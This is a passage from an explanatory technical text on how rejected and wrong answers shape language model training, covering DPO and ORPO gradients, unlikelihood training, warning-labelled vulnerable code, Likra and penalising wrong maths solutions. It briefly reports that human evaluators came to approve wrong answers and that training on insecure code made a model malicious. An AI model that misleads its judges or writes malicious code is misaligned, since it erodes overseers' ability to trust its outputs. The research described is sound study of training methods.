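With scores of 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C, the probability-weighted average is 0.71. A's logit then rises by 0.145, while B's falls by 0.003 and C's by 0.142. Each change still depends on the answer's probability, because the policy has to produce an answer before the reward model can score it, but it now also depends on the answer's quality.

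### Answers that move together

In the example, training can change each answer's logit independently, but a language model's answers share parameters, so the probabilities of similar answers tend to rise and fall together.

A first-order approximation shows how much. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to raise the log-probability of an answer $y$, the log-probability of another answer $y'$ changes by about

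$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The dot product is positive when parameter changes that favour $y$ also favour $y'$. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) uses this kind of expansion to track the effects of single updates in models that handle both images and text.

A good and a bad reply to the same prompt usually share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so SFT on the good one can easily make the bad one more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and tracked the probabilities of both answers in each pair. The rejected answers became more likely along with the chosen ones, and were sometimes the more likely of the two.

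Training on A can make both A and C more likely, even though probabilities must add up to one, because the two replies are a tiny part of everything the model could write. Suppose A and C start at 1% each, and the other 98% covers a huge number of texts that don't resemble an assistant's reply. A and C each have their own parameter, and they share one that raises both, which might stand for "sounds like an assistant". An SFT step of size one on A raises the shared parameter by 0.98 and A's own by 0.99, and lowers C's own by only 0.01. A rises from 1% to 6.7%, and C from 1% to 2.4%.

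With more steps, C peaks at about 4.3% and then falls, because most of the probability available elsewhere has already moved to A, and A's further gains come partly from C. Real training can show similar reversals. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracks a model's confidence in several representative kinds of answer during SFT and describes curves that change direction at different points for different kinds of answer.

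The shared parameter may also explain why the probabilities of Hong and colleagues' rejected answers rose nearly as much as those of the chosen ones. On a prompt the model hasn't trained on yet, SFT hasn't adjusted anything specific to either answer. It has only taught the model what assistants' replies are like in general, which makes both answers more likely.

A preference pair cancels this common part, because raising A increases the shared parameter by 0.98 and lowering C decreases it by 0.98. Half a step on the pair raises A from 1% to 1.6% and lowers C to 0.6%. The update acts mainly on what distinguishes the answers, which a demonstration leaves out. But it does almost nothing to make the model sound like an assistant, so developers still need another way to teach that, usually SFT.

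Hong and colleagues combine the two. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which makes long answers comparable with short ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When they trained the same small model on the same data with $\lambda = 1$, the probability of the chosen answers rose about as much as under SFT, while that of the rejected answers fell. They used odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected answer's tokens too strongly in a model that hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation.

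The rise in the probability of rejected answers under SFT isn't always a fault, because many of them are still far better than the web text a base model would otherwise produce. But SFT does little to stop this rise or to teach the model the difference between the preferred and rejected replies.

### The gradient of DPO

DPO's loss depends only on that difference. If $u = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the gap between the two answers' scores, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. As before, each score is $\beta$ times the change in the answer's log-probability from the reference model.

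The derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, and $1 - \sigma(u) = \sigma(-u)$. Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap therefore gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{du} = -\frac{\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))}{\sigma(u)} = -\sigma(-u)$$

The reference model is frozen, so its terms disappear when we differentiate $u$ with respect to the policy's parameters. By the chain rule,

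$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so it raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The bracket is the same as the paired update in the three-answer example. The derivation in the appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper has the two answers swapped. The formula is right in their main text and in Lambert's step-by-step version in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

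The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 0.88 when the rejected answer leads by two. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and little weight to pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model, because the scores measure change since that model. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the model is a thousand times more likely to give the rejected answer than the chosen one. ORPO has no reference model, so its corresponding weight depends on the current odds. If the rejected answer's odds are nine times the chosen answer's, the pair has a weight of 0.9 from the first step.

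DPO's weight falls more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. In the three-answer example, the paired update raised the odds of A against C from 2.5 to 6.8, which increased their natural logarithm by one. That change would reduce the weight from 0.5 to 0.27 with $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.475 with $\beta = 0.1$, so training with the smaller $\beta$ would keep raising the odds for much longer.

The weight can also make training worse when a pair is mislabelled. A model that has correctly learned the labellers' preferences will rank the two answers in the opposite order to the label, and DPO will then give that pair extra weight. This could happen quite often, since the agreement rate in the summarisation project suggested that about one label in six was wrong.

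The gradient also doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. DPO rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and that gap can widen while both become less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes this pattern in earlier experiments. In its own test, which tracked 500 coding examples, SFT raised the model's confidence in the preferred answers throughout training.

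### Unlikelihood training

Training against unwanted text is older than DPO. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) used it in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Its predictions also included only about 11,600 distinct tokens, compared with 18,900 in the human text.

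Their remedy was to name some tokens at each position as negative candidates and penalise the model for giving them probability. If $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of candidates at position $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \,\in\, \mathcal{C}_t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct token $x_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The candidates were the tokens that had already appeared in the text, except the correct one. Penalizing them discourages repetition and the overuse of common words, which are usually among the earlier tokens.

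In the three-answer example, with A as the correct token, C as the only negative candidate and $\alpha = 1$, the logits of A, B and C change by +0.625, −0.225 and −0.4. Ordinary training would change them by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The penalty doubles the decrease in C's logit and reduces the decrease in B's, which is not a negative candidate. If C had a probability above 0.5, the update would raise B's logit as well as A's.

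Welleck and colleagues also applied the penalty to the model's own writing. They had the model continue a passage, then penalised the tokens in any repeated sequences. Fewer than 1,500 such updates substantially reduced the repetition. Today this would be called an on-policy negative signal, with a simple rule determining what to penalise.

How hard training pushes against C depends on the form of the penalty. The unlikelihood term on its own changes C's logit by $-p_C$, so the push fades as the model stops producing C. Directly minimising $\log p(C)$ changes the logit by $-(1 - p_C)$, so the push grows as C becomes less likely. When $p_C$ falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the unlikelihood change shrinks from −0.2 to −0.01, while the direct change grows from −0.8 to −0.99. The direct version therefore pushes hardest against an answer that the model has practically stopped giving, and its loss has no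 lower bound.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline for DPO that raised $\log p$ of the chosen answer and lowered $\log p$ of the rejected one, without DPO's weight. They call it "unlikelihood" after the 2019 method for reducing repetition, although it lacks that method's fading penalty. On Reddit posts it produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when". They attribute this to minimising the rejected answer's likelihood without constraint, and they left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. DPO prevents the same collapse differently from the 2019 method, with a weight that shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows.

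Preference pairs add to the 2019 method a way to identify faults that no simple rule can catch. A program can easily find a repeated phrase, but only a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, can notice that a reply about a teddy bear is unkind.

### Testing a guess

Yoav Goldberg's essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) gives a general reason why a learner would need negative signals. With demonstrations, the teacher chooses the examples, so a careless or hostile teacher can leave the learner with a false rule by omitting the examples that would refute it. A learner that can try its own answers and be told when they are wrong is much harder to mislead.

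Suppose all the demonstrations in a set are both thorough and long. They fit the rule "be long" just as well as they fit "be thorough". A model that has learned "be long" might answer a question about the capital of France with five paragraphs, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't correct it. If the model writes those five paragraphs during training and a judge prefers a one-line answer, that comparison is the first training example that contradicts "be long".

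Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any training in which the model writes answers and something outside it scores or compares them. His argument therefore covers DPO on pairs sampled from the model. It applies less well to pairs written by other models, because the rejected answers contain those models' mistakes. For example, a pair in which the rejected answer is curt can't correct a model whose only fault is rambling.

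The argument is about worst cases, and it somewhat understates what SFT can do. Because probabilities add up to one, any probability a model gives to answers absent from the demonstrations leaves less for the demonstrated answers, which raises the training loss. If the demonstrations included a realistic number of short questions with short answers, the rule "be long" would fit them badly, and SFT would correct the model without any rejected answers. Negative feedback is most useful where the demonstrations have gaps that nobody has noticed. Goldberg himself acknowledges that a careless demonstrator may or may not be a problem in practice.

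He also assumes that the teacher answers truthfully. Human judges don't always do so. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators came to approve 65% of the wrong answers. If a learner tests its guesses against such judges, they may confirm its false rules.

A rejected answer can also teach less than a demonstration. If a question has a thousand equally plausible answers and only one is correct, rejecting a wrong one leaves 999 possibilities, whereas a demonstration shows the correct one. A rejection is most informative when the model was likely to give the rejected answer and can already produce a better one.

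Goldberg puts more weight on another argument, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. When people ask a model for facts, they want it to answer from what it knows and otherwise admit that it doesn't know. Someone writing demonstrations can't see what the model knows, so SFT can encourage the model to invent facts, a risk that Gekhman and colleagues later tested. Invented answers are usually wrong, so they score badly under reinforcement learning, which discourages the model from inventing them.

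He suggests scoring correct answers very high, "I don't know" somewhat low and wrong answers strongly negative. A simple version shows the effect. Give a correct answer 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −3. A model that is right with probability $q$ can then expect

$$q - 3(1-q) = 4q - 3$$

points from answering, so it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Ordinary demonstrations contain nothing like the −3. But the model has to say "I don't know" occasionally before reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so, and Goldberg therefore proposes teaching the phrase with some SFT first. He also warns that either method may teach a model to use it too often.

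Goldberg goes too far in claiming that this argument makes reinforcement learning necessary. Gekhman and colleagues greatly reduced wrong answers using plain SFT on "I don't know" demonstrations, but they still needed judgements of the model's own answers to know which demonstrations to write.

### Bad code with a warning label

An apparently simpler alternative is to put the bad answer into a demonstration and label it as bad. Textbooks often do this, and a programmer who reads "do not use" above a piece of code knows not to use it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether a language model also learns to avoid answers labeled as bad.

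He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on ordinary code mixed with a small share of material about security flaws. In one condition, that material was vulnerable code presented as correct, and in another, it was vulnerable code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Other conditions used descriptions of the flaws without code, passing references in fiction and news, or extra examples of secure code. He then asked each model to write programs that could easily contain these flaws, such as database queries.

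| Training material | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with the warning format |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code, no warning | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings did little or nothing to stop the model from learning the code. The model also copied the warnings into every output.

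This happens because minimizing the SFT loss raises the probability of every token in the answer, including the warning and the code beneath it. The word "not" affects what the model predicts next, but it doesn't reverse the sign of anything in the loss. In the training data, vulnerable code reliably followed "DO NOT USE", so a model that predicts the data well will write the warning and then the code.

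The experiment is small. Enkhbayar doesn't state how many outputs he tested, but every percentage of vulnerable code in the table is a multiple of 1/30, which would fit 30 outputs per condition. With so few, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is about ±20 percentage points, so the result can't show that warnings make no difference. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is far too large to attribute to chance. The count also doesn't distinguish insecure code that is labelled as insecure from insecure code that the model presents as safe, which is more dangerous to a user.

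Enkhbayar argues that the model represents describing a flaw and committing it in the same way. Using a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, he found one feature that was strongly active for vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and nearly inactive for safe code. This evidence is limited because the code was of the same kind with and without the warning, so some shared activity is to be expected, and because he looked for the feature in a different model, Gemma-2-2B. One of his other tests also suggests that the model can still distinguish describing a flaw from committing it. Most instructions to write secure code had no effect, but telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate of vulnerable code to zero.

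Context can change what else a model learns from bad code. Training GPT-4o on Betley and colleagues' insecure code didn't make it malicious when the user in the examples had requested the code for a security class. But those examples still didn't teach the model to avoid writing insecure code.

The same snippet could teach the model what to avoid if it were the rejected answer in a preference pair, with a secure version as the chosen answer. The log-probability of its tokens would then enter the loss with the opposite sign, so training could make the code less likely without the model having to understand a warning.

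## How much do negative examples improve a model, and which ones?

Researchers can measure what rejected answers add by training two models on the same preference pairs and letting only one use the rejected answers. SFT on the chosen answers and DPO make a natural comparison, because both push up the probability of the chosen answer but only DPO also pushes down the probability of the rejected one.

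### The same pairs with and without rejected answers

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on two public datasets. For AlpacaFarm, a model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote both answers to each prompt. For UltraFeedback, the answers came from stronger models such as GPT-4, and the model being trained had 7 billion parameters. The researchers treated a separate reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. DPO improved these scores more than SFT on the chosen answers did on both datasets, and by a wide margin on UltraFeedback.

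The benefit of negative examples depended on how much the model had to change. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with invented preferences about length, so that they knew the true reward. When the shorter answer was always preferred, the SFT model rarely wrote the best answers, and DPO did much better than SFT on the chosen answers. When the answer closest to the average length was preferred, the SFT model already wrote such answers most of the time, and the two methods did about equally well. In a third version, the shorter answer was again preferred, but the researchers cut most of the training answers short so that the data was unlike the model's own writing. DPO was again much better.

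They found the same pattern for on-policy data. They varied how many answers the policy generated before each round of updates, since with a large batch the later updates use answers from an outdated policy. Fresher answers helped when the comparisons favored short answers, and made little difference when they favored answers of average length.

The benefits of fresh answers and a negative signal add up. Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs that the current policy had written and a reward model had ranked. When the best answers were rare, this version learned faster and ended up better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs, which lacks fresh answers. It also beat on-policy training without a negative signal, which only imitates the policy's best answers. PPO uses both fresh answers and a negative signal but still did worse than on-policy DPO here, though the researchers don't claim that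 this would hold in general.

Their cleanest test of the negative signal used a toy problem in which each answer was a string of ten symbols. They started with a method that imitates only the best of several answers, then added a term that lowers the probability of bad ones. Adding this term closed most of the performance gap with a method related to DPO.

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results with two versions of the KL divergence. Imitating good answers minimises the divergence from the best policy $q$ to the model $p$, while reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction. Take two answers that the model finds equally likely, each with probability $p$, but to which the best policy gives different probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. If each answer has its own logit, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the logarithm of their odds by

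$$\eta\,(q_1 - q_2) \;\text{ when imitating,} \qquad \eta\, p\, \log\frac{q_1}{q_2} \;\text{ with reinforcement learning.}$$

Suppose the model gives each of two answers 40% of the time, and the best policy gives the first 50% of the time and the second 0.1%. The imitation step is $0.5\,\eta$ and the reinforcement learning step is $2.5\,\eta$, five times as large. Imitation hardly distinguishes an answer that should be rare from one that should almost never occur, but reinforcement learning does, because its step depends on the logarithm of the best policy's probabilities.

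The advantage disappears when the factor $p$ is small. If the model gives each answer only 1% of the time, the reinforcement learning step shrinks to $0.06\,\eta$, and imitation is eight times as fast. Judgements of a model's own answers therefore can't change it much unless it already produces those answers fairly often.

These experiments used small models and relied on a reward model in place of human judgments. Longer training might also narrow some of the gaps, because in the simple case that Tajwar and colleagues analysed, minimising either kind of divergence leads to the same policy after enough steps.

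### Subtracting a model trained on wrong answers

In DPO, the chosen and rejected answers act on the same parameters, which makes it hard to give a model many of one and few of the other. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated them by training two copies of a model. One copy learned from questions with correct answers and the other from questions with wrong answers, both by ordinary SFT. To choose between the options in a multiple-choice question, they scored each answer $a$ to question $q$ by

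$$\log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q)$$

where $p_+$ is the copy trained on correct answers and $p_-$ the copy trained on wrong ones. An answer scores well if the first copy finds it likelier than the second does. They call the combination Likra, short for likelihood ratio.

The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions such as "Which substance is a compound?" Training used 6,615 questions and testing used 1,172. In another test, HellaSwag, a model picks the best continuation of a short text. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

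| Model | ARC: before | ARC: SFT | ARC: Likra | HellaSwag: before | HellaSwag: SFT | HellaSwag: Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Likra beat SFT by 12 to 18 points in every row. Most of the gain on ARC came suddenly, after a few hundred wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Likra worked almost as well when the untrained base model replaced the copy trained on correct answers, so the wrong answers account for nearly all of the improvement.

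A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already knew most of the correct answers but also gave high probability to other plausible ones. Their measurements on new questions fit this. Training on correct answers made correct answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of the most likely wrong option. Training a copy of the model on wrong answers made wrong options much more likely and correct ones less likely, although that copy had never seen a correct answer marked as such. Subtracting that copy's score therefore lowers the scores of wrong options the most.

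### Is it only cancelling common phrases?

Subtraction can also help in a less interesting way, by correcting for how common a phrase is. A language model gives high probability to common phrases whether or not they answer the question. Suppose the first copy gives "salt water" a probability of 0.04 and "table salt", the correct answer, 0.02, because people write about salt water more often. A second copy whose output didn't depend on the question might give them 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing the first copy's probabilities by the second's gives 1.3 and 2, so "table salt" wins even though the second copy provides no information about compounds.

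One of Hamdan and Yuret's results suggests that this happens. They trained the second copy on ARC questions paired with unrelated text from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano". These pairs don't show which substances are compounds, but the combined model still reached 70%, about 4 points above SFT. Training on random answers may teach a copy to ignore the question, so that the probability it gives each answer roughly reflects how common that answer is in general.

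Those 4 points probably understate the effect, since a copy trained on text about pianos gives a poor estimate of how common different scientific phrases are. A third kind of training data, wrong answers taken from other ARC questions, gives a better estimate. These answers had the right style and vocabulary but no link to the question, so a copy trained on them should cancel the frequency of scientific phrases fairly well. Wrong options from the same question still worked better, which suggests that the copy trained on them also learned something about how a tempting mistake relates to its question.

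Even that could be partly an artefact of the tests. People who write multiple-choice questions may phrase the wrong options in recognisable ways, and a program wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, so the second copy could have learned to recognise the style of wrong answers. A direct check would be to replace the second copy with one that scores each answer without seeing the question. Hamdan and Yuret don't report such a test, so we don't know how much of the 15-point gain on ARC reflects better judgement of the answers.

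The method also differs from training with a negative signal, because each copy learns only to imitate and the subtraction happens when the developer compares their scores. The pair can judge finished answers, but Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that it can't easily be used to write text. Their result shows that wrong answers can make a model better at recognising right ones. As discussed in earlier sections, that doesn't guarantee the model will write them.

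### Penalising wrong answers and nothing else

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested a negative signal on a model that writes its own answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and a program checked the final answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Zhu and colleagues also trained one model only on its correct solutions and another only on its wrong ones, to make those less likely.

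They measured success by pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Running exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they collected a larger number $n$ for each problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and averaged

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With four attempts of which one is correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%.

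Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt, while pass@256 measures the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. A model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70% however many attempts it gets. One that solves every problem half of the time scores 50% with one attempt but over 99% with eight. A model that has narrowed to one way of solving each problem tends to do badly on pass@256.

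The table shows both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH: pass@1 | MATH: pass@256 | AIME: pass@1 | AIME: pass@256 | AMC: pass@1 | AMC: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
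| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training that only penalised wrong solutions improved pass@1 almost as much as full reinforcement learning did, and kept pass@256 at or above the original model's level. Training that only rewarded correct solutions also improved pass@1, but on MATH the resulting model did worse than the original once both had four attempts. The AIME figures are much less certain than the MATH figures because AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

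The contrast was sharper with the second model, Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before it answers, in its "thinking" mode, or skip that step. In thinking mode, it solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking mode off to see whether training could bring out the same ability. After training that penalised wrong solutions, it solved 94.0% of the problems at the first attempt and 98.0% with 64 attempts. With GRPO, it solved 93.9% and 98.2%. Rewarding only correct solutions did not improve its scores on any of the three tests and significantly lowered them on MATH and AMC23.

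Zhu and colleagues got the best overall results on the first model by keeping both signals but giving correct solutions a tenth of the weight. Pass@1 on MATH was 76.6% and pass@256 was 96.7%. Some positive signal also seems necessary in the long run, because performance declined when they only penalised wrong solutions for hundreds of steps.

### Why other solutions survive

To explain the difference, Zhu and colleagues worked out how one sampled token changes the logits of all the tokens that could have stood in its place. If the sampled token $y$ has probability $\pi_y$ and belongs to a wrong solution, the changes are proportional to

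$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) \;\text{ for } y, \qquad +\pi_y\,\pi_v \;\text{ for every other token } v$$

For a correct solution, the signs are the other way round.

If a wrong solution contains a token with a probability of 0.6, and the alternatives have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, training lowers the sampled token's logit by 0.24 and raises the others' by 0.18 and 0.06. These increases are proportional to the alternatives' existing probabilities. If the sampled token had been part of a correct solution, training would have lowered both alternatives' logits, even if one of them led to another correct solution.

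The formula also has little effect on tokens the model is confident about. Every token in a wrong solution gets the same penalty, including ordinary words and correct steps. But a token with a probability of 0.99 has its logit lowered by only 0.0099, so the penalty mostly affects tokens the model was uncertain about.

This explanation is incomplete, because on average the two kinds of training should do the same thing. The policy's chance of a correct solution and its chance of a wrong one add up to one, so

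$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{correct}) = -\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

Rewarding correct solutions and penalising wrong ones produce the same update when averaged over every solution the policy could write. Rewarding one correct solution makes the other correct ones less likely, but they regain that probability when the policy samples them and they are rewarded in turn. The differences in the table must therefore come from how training approximates that average, with eight solutions per problem and several updates on each batch.

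Training on correct samples can reduce the variety of a model's solutions. Suppose the policy already solves a problem every time, using method A in 90% of its solutions and method B in 10%. Learning only from wrong solutions would leave the policy unchanged, because it makes no mistakes, but learning from correct solutions still updates it towards whatever it sampled. With eight samples, there is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that none uses method B, and the update then makes B rarer. When B does appear, its probability gets a larger increase, and the two effects balance on average. But the random changes accumulate, and once B has become very rare, the policy hardly ever samples it, so B is unlikely to recover.

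Zhu and colleagues found results that fit this account when they tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Entropy fell quickly in the model that learned from correct solutions, fell more slowly under PPO and GRPO, and stayed close to its original level in the model that learned only from wrong ones.

This result may not carry over to human comparisons, because the rewards were verifiable. A program can verify that a final answer is wrong, but a rejected answer in a preference pair has only lost to another and may be quite good. Zhu and colleagues note that scores from a reward model have the same problem. Developers usually subtract the average score of a batch, so the same answer can count as positive in a weak batch and negative in a strong one. The result may also depend on the two models tested, which both came from the Qwen family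 and were already strong at mathematics. Penalising mistakes moves probability towards other answers the model was already likely to give, so it would help less if those answers were worse.

### Plausible mistakes

Researchers have long suspected that some mistakes are more useful for learning than others. Hamdan and Yuret trace the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on how a program learns concepts from examples, which stressed the value of near-misses. In their own experiments, near-misses were the most effective negative examples, giving a score of about 81% on ARC compared with 70% for unrelated text.

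A rejected answer improves a model most when the model was likely to give it, and training on a preference pair mainly changes how the model handles the differences between the two answers. Near-misses make good negative examples because the model is likely to give them and they differ from the preferred answer mainly in their mistakes.

In mathematics, many of a model's own wrong solutions are careless or badly formatted, so near-misses can be hard to collect. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce them. They first fitted a reward model to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and it ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning whose goal was partly reversed:

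| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proper format, wrong answer | 1, plus bonuses for a high reward model score and good reasoning |
| Proper format, correct answer | only the bonus for good reasoning |
| Broken format | −1 |

Without the penalty for broken format, a model could guarantee a wrong answer by writing one that the checking program can't read. Another language model judged the quality of the reasoning. The model trained this way argues smoothly towards wrong answers. In one published example, the reward model gave this model's wrong solution a score of 3.34, slightly above the 3.21 it gave the correct solution. An ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13.

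Di and colleagues used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO, and correct solutions from the model they wanted to improve as the chosen answers. They tested this on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all already trained with reinforcement learning, using seven sets of questions, five of them in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score rose by 2.03% over reinforcement learning alone. The plausible mistakes were the only kind of negative example that improved on reinforcement learning in all three models. The other kinds included ordinary wrong solutions, which were sampled and then sorted by their final answer.

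The gain is small for the work involved, which includes training a reward model and a second language model. The comparison also changes more than plausibility, because the ordinary wrong solutions and the manufactured ones came from different sources. A model trained with DPO can lower its loss by learning to tell the sources apart without learning to tell good reasoning from bad. Sorting the ordinary mistakes by reward model score and keeping only the convincing ones would test plausibility more directly.

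Near-misses are also harder to use when people supply the labels. In all of these experiments the researchers knew the correct answers, so even convincing mistakes were labelled correctly. Human judges are least reliable on such mistakes, as Wen and colleagues' reading task showed, and when a judge prefers one, preference optimisation makes the model more likely to repeat it. The most informative pairs are therefore also the most likely to reinforce mistakes, and a developer without an automatic check may do better with mistakes that judges can see.

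### Wrong solutions as demonstrations

Di and colleagues describe 2026 work by Tian and colleagues, which found that SFT on wrong reasoning, as if it were an ordinary demonstration, can make a model better at kinds of problem that the training data didn't cover. This suggests that wrong solutions do more than show a model what to avoid, since SFT raises their probability. Di and colleagues used this approach as a baseline, and it didn't improve on reinforcement learning in every one of their three models, so the benefit isn't dependable.

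The most likely explanation is that most steps in a wrong solution are correct. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the eighth step, SFT on it trains the model on seven correct steps along with the error and whatever follows from it. The model may also learn useful habits that don't depend on the final answer, such as setting out the problem and checking a result. Unrelated material like the vulnerable code in Enkhbayar's experiment works differently, because the main thing the model could learn from that code was its flaw.

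This complicates the case for negative signals, because a penalty on the whole solution also lowers the probability of the seven correct steps. In a preference pair, the chosen solution can cancel much of this effect if it begins in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues' gradient also helps somewhat, but it protects only tokens that already have a very high probability. When the model is learning an unfamiliar method, even its correct steps lack that high probability, so the penalty could make them less likely.

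Developers have tried to keep the good steps in wrong solutions and mark the bad ones. Di and colleagues list methods in which a stronger model corrects a wrong solution, and others that put a label before wrong solutions during SFT. Rewriting turns a negative example into a demonstration, so it requires a person or model that can find and fix the error. Labeling avoids that work, but a model that learns to write wrong solutions after a label may not learn to avoid them when the label is absent.

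### Different roles in DPO, PPO and GRPO

A negative signal may also do different things in different methods. The 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) compares its role in DPO, PPO and GRPO.

Both of the reinforcement learning methods decide what to push down by computing an advantage, which says how much better an answer did than expected. Training raises the probability of whatever has a positive advantage and lowers that of whatever has a negative one. PPO gets its expectation from a separate network and computes an advantage for each token. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, needs no such network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

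$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The correct answers each get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If six are correct, the figures are 0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore penalises a mistake most heavily on prompts where the policy rarely makes one, and it learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

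To see what each part of the training contributes, Wang and colleagues took the fully trained model's answers and estimated, at earlier checkpoints, whether the next update would make those answers more likely. The estimate is the dot product of two gradients, one for the training loss and one for a loss on the final answers. Because gradients add up, they could compute it separately for the part of the update that raises probabilities and the part that lowers them.

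In DPO, the effect of negative examples depended on the prompts. On new prompts from the same collection as the training data, the positive part of DPO moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from a different collection, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative part worked against this. Later, the negative part moved the model towards those answers and the positive part worked against this. Pythia and Qwen models both showed this switch.

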